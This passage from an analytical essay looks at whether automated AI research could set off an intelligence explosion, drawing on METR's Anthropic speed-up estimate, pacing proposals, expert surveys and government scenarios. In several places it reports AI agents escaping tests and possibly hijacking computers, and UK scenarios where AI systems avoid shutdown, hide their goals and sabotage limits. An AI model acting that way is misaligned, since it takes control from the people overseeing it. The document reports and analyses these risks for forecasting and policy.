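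METR's report was their main reason. It implied that Anthropic was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would without using AI. Less than three months earlier, even in the group's most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4%.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the automated researcher would arrive. In one, they extrapolated AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue.

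| Method | Allows for further speed-up from automation | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through recent gains in research taste | No | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | No | Late 2027 |
| Trend in employees' estimates of how much AI helps them | No | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, matched to a 1.7-fold speed-up | Yes | February 2027 |

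Three of these methods assume no further acceleration and still give dates within two years. The full model's date is five to seven months earlier than the date from research taste alone, partly because the full model usually assumes that AI already has better research taste. The forecast for automated research therefore depends mostly on the current rate, although that is the faster rate METR found at Anthropic. Acceleration matters much more after research is automated, because the group expects automated researchers to soon produce AI that can do all white-collar work.

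thezvi was less confident, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warning against treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano, points to AI's progress in mathematics in passages that Smith quotes on Noahpinion. He recalls that AI couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but had recently solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. He thinks AI research is similar to the kind of mathematics that AI does best, because its results can be checked, which lets AI practise on thousands of examples, and because much of its progress comes from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields.

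Patel estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person does. AI already works about ten times as fast as a person, and working through nights and weekends would multiply its weekly output by another four or so. By Greenblatt's formula, speeding up labour 50 times would make research about nine times as fast if computing power stayed the same. This large speedup would lead to an explosion only if new ideas didn't become harder to find too quickly.

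### The case that the loop is too weak

An AI system can check a formal proof without building anything, but testing an idea for a better model may take weeks on expensive chips. Naam accepts that AI is becoming superhuman in fields where computers can generate unlimited practice problems and check the answers without waiting for people or physical processes. He doubts that this skill brings equally good judgement in other fields.

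He also used OpenAI's records of real research work. Over the first seven months of 2026, its models completed, without human help, 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. At that rate, AI would complete only 22% of projects made up of ten such tasks if any failure ruined the project. The true figure would be higher because AI can notice and repair some of its mistakes, but self-improvement without people would require completing far more than ten tasks in a row.

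Naam's estimate that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself is easier to picture if k stands for the further progress that each unit of progress sets off. A loop that just sustains itself has a k of 1, so the estimate puts k between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, one unit of progress leads to 0.2 more, which leads to 0.04 more, and so on. The total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k) = 1.25

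The loop would then increase the progress that people, chips and money produce by themselves by a quarter. Naam expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point, but thinks a runaway loop would require a major conceptual breakthrough.

METR's later findings suggest a stronger loop. In the same simple model, a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI requires a k of about 0.4, which is at least twice Naam's estimate but less than half the value required for a self-sustaining loop. Even 0.4 could be too high, because a company may get a one-time benefit when its researchers first learn to work with AI agents.

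According to Noahpinion, Garicano and Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before. They also fitted an economic model of self-improvement, and the results suggested that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find.

Rising costs alone don't rule out an explosion. In the top row of the first table, each doubling takes 20% more research than the last, but progress still runs away because AI's research speeds up by more than 20%. Past spending mostly paid for human researchers and chips, so it is weak evidence of how costs would change if AI supplied nearly all the labour. Garicano and Imas give a good reason to expect the loop to meet resistance, but how much is still uncertain.

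Davidson thought METR's findings made an explosion more likely, but that it "could still go either way". Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in its training compute. This counts against the most extreme view of the chip shortage, that extra research labour is almost useless without more chips. The shortage could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace.

### Smooth growth can cross a critical point

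Even if the loop is too weak today, steady progress could strengthen it. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one new neutron, and grows exponentially if the average is slightly more than one. Adding a little more uranium is enough to move the reaction smoothly from the first case to the second.

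k is like the number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in a chain reaction. At a k of 0.5, the loop doubles the rate of progress, and at 0.9 it multiplies the rate by ten. At 1 or above, the loop sustains itself without outside input. AI that improved steadily could raise k by taking over one research task after another, so progress that has followed a straight line on a capability chart could still accelerate.

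The comparison leaves out that discoveries in AI get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which pushes k down. The comparison also implies that people might get some warning. If k rose slowly, progress would reach twice its normal rate, and later five times, before the loop could sustain itself. But k might jump instead. If AI could do every research task except one, the people doing that task would limit the pace of the whole process until AI learned it.

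The supplement argues that the danger only requires AI to keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, whether quickly or slowly. On this view, even the worst outcome doesn't require acceleration, and a possible critical point is a reason to act early. The argument sets no date, so it doesn't settle whether such an outcome could arrive within five years.

### Anthropic's test of the rate

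Anthropic's threshold for research speed amounts to making two years of progress in one, with AI plausibly the cause. Progress from buying chips faster doesn't count. In the simple model above, a doubling caused by AI corresponds to a k of 0.5, so reaching the threshold could be a warning that the loop is about halfway to sustaining itself.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than twofold. According to 80,000 Hours, METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from Anthropic's private test scores, and Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the twofold threshold. The company had planned that, by that point, it would make its models much harder to steal and monitor everything in its own AI development.

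The philosopher Toby Ord disputes the twofold figure. He points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, which usually brings a one-time jump. Allowing for this, he says, reduces the speed-up to a factor of about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but were the part of its analysis that Anthropic had left unredacted.

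Doubling the overall rate of progress would take a lot of help from AI. Cotra reasons that if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or roughly four- to ninefold. After months of faster progress, the easy ideas have been used up, and the figure may be closer to tenfold. Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day outside the company.

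The threshold could therefore trigger late. Kwa's estimate is lower than Cotra's because he considers only the speed of research, but a doubling still takes labour 3.5 times as fast, which basically requires AI to do more than 90% of the coding. Growth in computing power can also hide part of the change. Only AI's contribution counts towards the threshold, so if computing power grew eightfold over the same period, research would be going about five times as fast when the company reached it.

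A threshold based on the rate of progress also can't detect danger that builds up steadily. A company whose models gained 14 ECI points every year for a decade would never cross it, whatever its models could do by the end. Anthropic's biology and chemistry thresholds cover some of the cases this one misses.

### Which harms need acceleration

Acceleration makes no difference to harms that existing models can cause. It would bring forward harms that need somewhat more capable models, leaving less time to prepare for them. A few harms probably need acceleration to happen within five years. The judgements in the table are rough, and those in the last two rows are the least certain.

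| Harm | Effect of acceleration |
|---|---|
| Break-ins using models that people can already download | None |
| Cyberattack that causes a national emergency | Comes sooner, perhaps by only weeks or months |
| Large fall in white-collar hiring | Comes sooner, but employers still need time to reorganise |
| Biological weapon made with AI's help | Comes sooner, with less time to build defences |
| AI takeover within a year or two | Probably requires it |
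| One company gaining an overwhelming lead over all others | Probably requires it |

Acceleration would bring some harms forward. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that in 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents like the one that escaped from OpenAI's tests could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He based that estimate on the accelerating pace of progress. At a steady pace, the agents would take longer to become that capable, but they could then do just as much damage.

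Acceleration could give one company an overwhelming lead by widening the gap between it and its rivals. At today's rate, a rival six months behind the leader is 7 ECI points behind. If both companies improved ten times as fast and the rival stayed six months behind, the gap would be 70 points. The leader might then be able to do things that no competitor or government could match.

A takeover within a year or two would need AI to improve much faster than it has so far, but a takeover in four or five years might not.

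### What slowing down would buy

Smith thinks the usual remedy, slowing progress down, could give safety research time to catch up if progress is steady, but would not prevent an explosion. If some level of capability sets one off, halving the rate of progress would only delay it from 2028 to 2030, say, or from 2032 to 2037. Preventing it would take a complete halt, which Smith considers impossible to arrange.

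Amodei also rejects a halt. In September 2026 he argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make their models safer. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. It would also regulate the pace of development and set a speed limit on self-improvement.

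The speed limit Amodei suggested would have a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of later ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that safety work would be exempt and that a government agency could extend the wait. An agency would regulate the pace by setting capability thresholds and blocking models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei did not propose specific values for these thresholds.

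Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and that Anthropic would extend the delay if its security wasn't good enough by January. The company also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original training date or what the company counts as safety work.

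Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Waiting periods cause longer delays because they apply again to each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long superintelligence would be delayed, so their figures are not independent of Lifland's.

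| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delays are short because a company can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the longest delay is much shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped for.

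The waiting period would mainly make each round of the loop take longer. A loop strong enough to run away would still do so, only later, which supports Smith's objection. Amodei called the waiting period "a control rod", but a control rod absorbs neutrons and so lowers k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would also limit how many AI systems they could run as researchers.

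OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to exceed certain limits, based partly on perplexity, until they can better understand and monitor AI. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers this useful but weaker than other proposals, partly because companies could manipulate the measure.

However, a short delay matters more when progress is faster. Under a 60-day rule, the AI that does the research is always at least 60 days old. At today's rate of progress, a 60-day-old model is about 2 ECI points behind the newest one, but at ten times that rate it would be 23 points behind. The rule would therefore restrain an explosion far more than ordinary progress. Four extra months would also lengthen a one-year explosion by a third, but a decade of steady progress by only 3%.

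Developers can also learn more from a month of delay now than they could have a few years ago. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have revealed little about dangerous AI. Today's models do both, and researchers can study how. During the delay, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and planned to move more than 100 others.

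How much four months would help depends on the work that remains. Four months could be enough to protect a model against theft or finish testing it. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, which the US probably could not manage without an agreement with China. Smith doubts that human researchers could keep up with an intelligence explosion.

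## How forecasters weigh rate against level

Two forecasters who agree about how fast AI will improve can still give very different odds of disaster if they disagree about what that AI would do to the world. In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey that asked about both the speed of AI progress and its effects. METR ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which collects experts' predictions and later checks their accuracy.

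### A threefold acceleration

Of the eighteen participants, eight had done technical research on AI or had experience forecasting its progress, and METR calls them experts. The other ten were superforecasters, who had either finished in the top 2% of a tournament funded by US intelligence or been very accurate on a public forecasting site.

METR asked how likely it was that AI progress, measured in effective compute, would become three times as fast before 2029. If a company trains a new model with twice the computing power of its old one, and uses better algorithms that need only half as much computing power for the same performance, effective compute rises fourfold. This is because the old algorithms would have needed four times the old model's computing power to match the new model.

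A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute grew by at least as large a factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it grew tenfold a year over those six years, it grew a millionfold, and matching that in two years would take thousandfold growth each year. METR put it more simply as every year bringing as much progress as the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5.

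No single benchmark can compare models that far apart, so participants had to imagine a panel of experts judging how much more economically valuable the later model was. METR saw signs in the written answers that some participants understood this idea differently from others.

| Median estimate | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
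| Each of four extreme events | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The extreme events included a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. METR chose them as signs of upheaval because it couldn't predict what form the upheaval would take. They are an imperfect measure of harm, since energy use could also double in an enormous economic boom.

Superforecasters and experts nearly agreed about acceleration once they assumed that AI could outperform people on long research projects. They still disagreed widely about the extreme events, even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. That assumption raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions, but the superforecasters started so low that their estimates hardly rose in absolute terms. Tripling both estimates, for example, would have taken the superforecasters from 0.5% to 1.5%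 and the experts from 18% to 54%.

Some arithmetic on the medians shows how little of the gap comes from different views about acceleration. The chance of an event is

P(event) = P(acceleration) × P(event if acceleration) + P(no acceleration) × P(event if no acceleration)

A superforecaster might give 8% to acceleration and 0.5% to the event. Even if the event could happen only after an acceleration, its chance given an acceleration would be 0.5/8, or about 6%. If this person adopted the experts' 20% for acceleration and changed nothing else, the chance of the event would rise to at most 1.25%, still far below 18%.

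The same formula suggests that the experts didn't think harm required a threefold acceleration. For acceleration to account for all the risk, an expert who gives it a 20% chance and the event an 18% chance would have to expect the event to follow acceleration 90% of the time. If the event followed half the time, acceleration would account for 10 of the 18 percentage points. The other 8 would come from futures without acceleration, in which the event would have a 10% chance. This calculation is rough because the medians for different questions may come from different people, and a smaller or later acceleration could account for some of the remaining risk.

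In this sample, most of the disagreement about harm concerned what AI would do to society. But the survey didn't cleanly separate rate from level. Experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant AGI, and they expected AGI to change energy use massively. Superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI, and they doubted that AGI would have such effects, citing technical and physical barriers and the likelihood that people would intervene. So part of the remaining gap may come from different assumptions about how capable AI would become. A better question would have fixed AI's level of capability and varied only the speed of progress.

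Eighteen people is also a small sample. Only five of the eight experts had a research background in machine learning or a higher degree in a relevant field, and METR says the group doesn't represent AI experts in general. Participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude, so a few more people could have changed the medians substantially. METR treats the results as only suggestive.

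### What economists expect at each level

A much larger survey did fix the level. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, questioned 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. Participants estimated the probability of each of three scenarios for AI in 2030, then predicted what would happen to the US economy in each.

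In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere human drivers can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can finish years of research in months or days. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

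Although their names suggest speeds, these scenarios describe levels of AI capability in 2030. AI that reaches the rapid scenario by steady progress counts the same as AI that reaches it in a late burst. The answers therefore show what people expect from a given level, but not whether it matters how AI got there.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Their growth forecasts differed surprisingly little across the three scenarios.

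| Median forecast of yearly US growth | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, all things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2045–2049, all things considered | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2045–2049, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The economists' most common explanation was slow diffusion. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Others expected an ageing population, trade wars or shortages of power and chips to cancel out some of the gains.

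They expected a clearer effect on work. At the start of 2025, 62.6% of American adults had a job or were looking for one. The median economist predicted that this share would fall to 61.5% by 2030 in the slow scenario and to 59.3% in the rapid one. That 2.2-percentage-point difference is smaller than the 3.2-point drop at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, but it would probably last much longer.

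When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario, they found a worrying tail below the median, with a 10% chance that the share of adults in the labour force would fall below about 53% by 2030. In today's adult population, a fall that large would take roughly 25 million people out of the labour force. That would be serious near-term harm by almost any standard, though it is an unlikely outcome of a scenario that economists think is itself unlikely.

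### Pace or effects

Karger and colleagues also wanted to know why forecasters disagree. Cunningham (2025) had argued that they mostly disagree "about the AI, not about the economics", so people who expected the same AI would expect much the same economy. To test this, Karger and colleagues divided the variance of the economists' forecasts (how widely they spread) into four parts.

| Source of the spread in forecasts | Growth, 2030 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
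|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about the effects of a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the effects of a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread in forecasts comes from individual economists being unsure. Differing views of AI's effects accounted for 98% of the disagreement between economists about growth and over 99% of their disagreement about work.

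The last row is so small because the economists expected only about one percentage point more growth in the rapid scenario than in the others. A quarter of them gave that scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more, but a 13-point gap in probability changes the overall growth forecast by only about 0.13 points. By contrast, the middle half of their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario itself ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%, a spread of 1.6 points.

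A weakness of this calculation is that it merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement over which of the two will happen as disagreement about effects. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario anything from a 17% to a 60% chance. But median forecast growth was 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one, so even that range shifts the overall forecast by only about 0.26 percentage points. Economists' forecasts within either scenario varied by more, 0.7 or 0.8 points, so the conclusion probably holds.

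Two people can also read the same description and picture different AI, which is a harder problem to correct. "Surpasses people at most tasks" covers both a system slightly better than the average professional and something close to superintelligence. If an economist pictures the first and an AI researcher the second, they disagree about capability, but their survey answers look like a disagreement about economics. This could explain some of the gap between the two groups' growth forecasts for the late 2040s.

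The participants may also be unusual, since only 147 of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted finished the survey. Views also vary widely within groups. In Bayesian Investor's *FRI’s Forecast of AI Impacts*, a superforecaster who took part recalls expecting other participants to predict less impact, but being shocked by how much less they predicted.

Growth forecasts are weak evidence about cyberattacks, which could close a country's hospitals for a week and barely change its growth rate over five years. The survey is much better evidence about jobs, and some participants did worry about the speed of change there. Retraining for displaced workers was the economists' favourite policy, supported by 72%, but several warned that in the rapid scenario AI might advance faster than people could retrain.

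One-off surveys also go out of date quickly because the facts about AI change every few months. FRI therefore runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Karger and colleagues describe as a three-year series of monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, and people in AI companies and policy. Asking the same people repeatedly can show whether news such as METR's findings on Anthropic changes their forecasts of AI's effects or only their forecasts of how fast AI advances.

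Forecasters expect the drop in entry-level hiring at top technology companies to persist without getting much worse. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports predictions for the 15 top technology companies, where people with up to a year's experience make up about 7% of new hires, down from 15% in 2023. The median expert expects the share to stay near 7% until 2040, while superforecasters expect it to recover to 10%. Some experts named AI as a cause. If they are right, young programmers could have a hard time finding work for 15 years even if AI progress doesn't speed up.

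### Official scenarios for 2030

Governments tend to plan with scenarios, which are descriptions of possible futures with no probabilities attached. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in February 2026, describes four, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues judged that the evidence ruled out none of them.

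The scenarios are illustrated partly with time horizons at a 50% success rate. The table shows the assumptions for every scenario except the first, in which capabilities stay roughly where they were in 2025.

| Scenario | Each doubling of the time horizon | Software task AI can complete in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | Takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress continues | Takes the same time | 24 days |
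| Progress accelerates | Takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month |

The meaning of "continues" can change quickly. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and a doubling time of seven months. By November 2026, METR had measured a horizon of 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. That horizon was already past the level that the "slows" scenario gives for 2030 if a day means eight working hours, and less than one doubling short of it if a day means 24 hours.

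At METR's latest pace, AI would reach the 24-day level in the OECD's "continues" scenario between autumn 2027 and spring 2028, again depending on how many hours count as a day. That is more than two years earlier than in the scenario. A government that prepares for this scenario is therefore preparing for a marked slowdown, at least on software tasks that a computer can check. The scenario may still be a reasonable guide to messier work, where AI has improved more slowly.

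Hobbs and colleagues describe what AI can do in the "continues" scenario but don't tie any particular harms to it. In that scenario, AI can complete month-long professional projects on a computer, deal with several people along the way and pursue a goal with little supervision, but it still can't learn on the job as flexibly as a person. Most of what the nine experts they interviewed expected for 2030 fell in the "slows" and "continues" scenarios, though all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

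According to the OECD, this work contributed to the safety assessment in the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the science of AI risk led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The review's writing team also advised Hobbs and colleagues, who interviewed Bengio, so any agreement between the two documents about the range of possible futures is not independent confirmation. Because the OECD attached no probabilities to its scenarios, they can add to the cases that a safety assessment considers but can't show which are likely.

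The UK's scenarios do describe harms. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five futures. By 2030, AI progress has slowed in two of them, continued in two and taken off in one. The report gives each future scores from 1 to 5. A high security score means that AI mostly behaves as intended and defenders contain most misuse, while a high displacement score means that AI replaces many workers.

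| Scenario | Progress | Capability | Security | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slowed | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | Slowed | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | Continued | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | Continued | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Take-Off | Taken off | 5 | 1 | 5 |

AI is equally capable in the two "continued" scenarios and can do most of a remote employee's work. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents have pushed countries to adopt shared safety standards, and unemployment is stable, though many workers have lost skills and can't cope when their AI fails. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of the people AI replaces find new jobs. Criminals still carry out serious attacks, and the use of AI in payment systems and other infrastructure could make each attack more damaging.

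Security is worse in Open Frontier, one of the slowed scenarios, than in either of these. Companies give away models almost as good as the best closed ones, and attackers use them to automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks. People occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and avoid being shut down. Slow Burn has the same capability score, but defenders generally keep up in that scenario.

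The Government Office for Science concluded that AI could do significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability. That fits the idea that harm doesn't need acceleration, but the office's scenarios are weak evidence for it. Their creators treated capability and security as separate uncertainties, then chose combinations that differed from one another. They included a future with weak security and slow progress because experts found it plausible, but nobody calculated how likely it was.

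In both "slowed" scenarios, AI keeps improving until about 2028, and even the lowest capability score stands for AI substantially better than that of mid-2026. Open Frontier therefore shows what two more years of progress could do if powerful models spread widely.

Take-Off is the only scenario in which automated research sets off rapid self-improvement and an AI system hides its goals, sabotages attempts to limit it and controls critical infrastructure. The British officials therefore placed the possible threat to human survival in the scenario where progress accelerates, and mass unemployment and serious cyberattacks in scenarios that don't require acceleration.

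### How good the forecasts have been

The longest test of such forecasts began in 2022 with the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists predicted developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and both groups had badly underestimated AI progress.

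| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, questions from school and university subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

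The specialists' more accurate forecasts of AI progress don't establish that their views on AI risk deserve more trust. Specialists also expected more progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, and there they were further off. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Specialists may expect more from their own fields, which would explain why they did better on AI and worse on climate.

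Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend, although FRI notes that the rule had an advantage because many questions were about things that change slowly. The rule's success modestly supports assuming a steady rate when no better information is available.

In a more recent test, Epoch AI reviewed predictions for 2025 by 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through the social network X or a newsletter about AI. The group was not typical, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

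| | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
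| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted most benchmark scores well but were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. Their largest benchmark error was in hacking, where AI has since caused the clearest harm. Some had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of attracting scrutiny.

Forecasters underestimated some effects of AI and overestimated others. They expected about half the revenue that the companies earned, but three times as much public concern as there was. Part of the revenue error came from the survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

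Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it, though such a rating can change without an attack. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters had made the opposite mistake about beginners in a real laboratory, overestimating what they could achieve with AI.

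Whether forecasters err more on capability or on impact seems to depend on who they are and when they are asked. In 2022, the tournament's participants underestimated how fast capability would rise. By 2025, people who followed AI closely could extrapolate from plenty of benchmark results, and they did so fairly accurately, but they had much less data on AI's effects. Epoch AI suggests collecting more of that data, which could improve forecasts of revenue or hiring within a few years but would help less with forecasting a catastrophe that has never happened.

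Forecasters' accuracy over a year or two also hasn't shown whose views on the larger risks to trust. In Epoch AI's review, participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. In FRI's tournament, people's short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. But FRI measured accuracy over all 38 answered questions, including those on weapons and climate technology, so the result doesn't show whether the people who did best on AI were more worried about it.

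None of the AI results that FRI and Epoch AI reported tested a forecast of serious harm on the scale of a national emergency. FRI expects the tournament's next batch of questions to resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and specialists gave it 9%.
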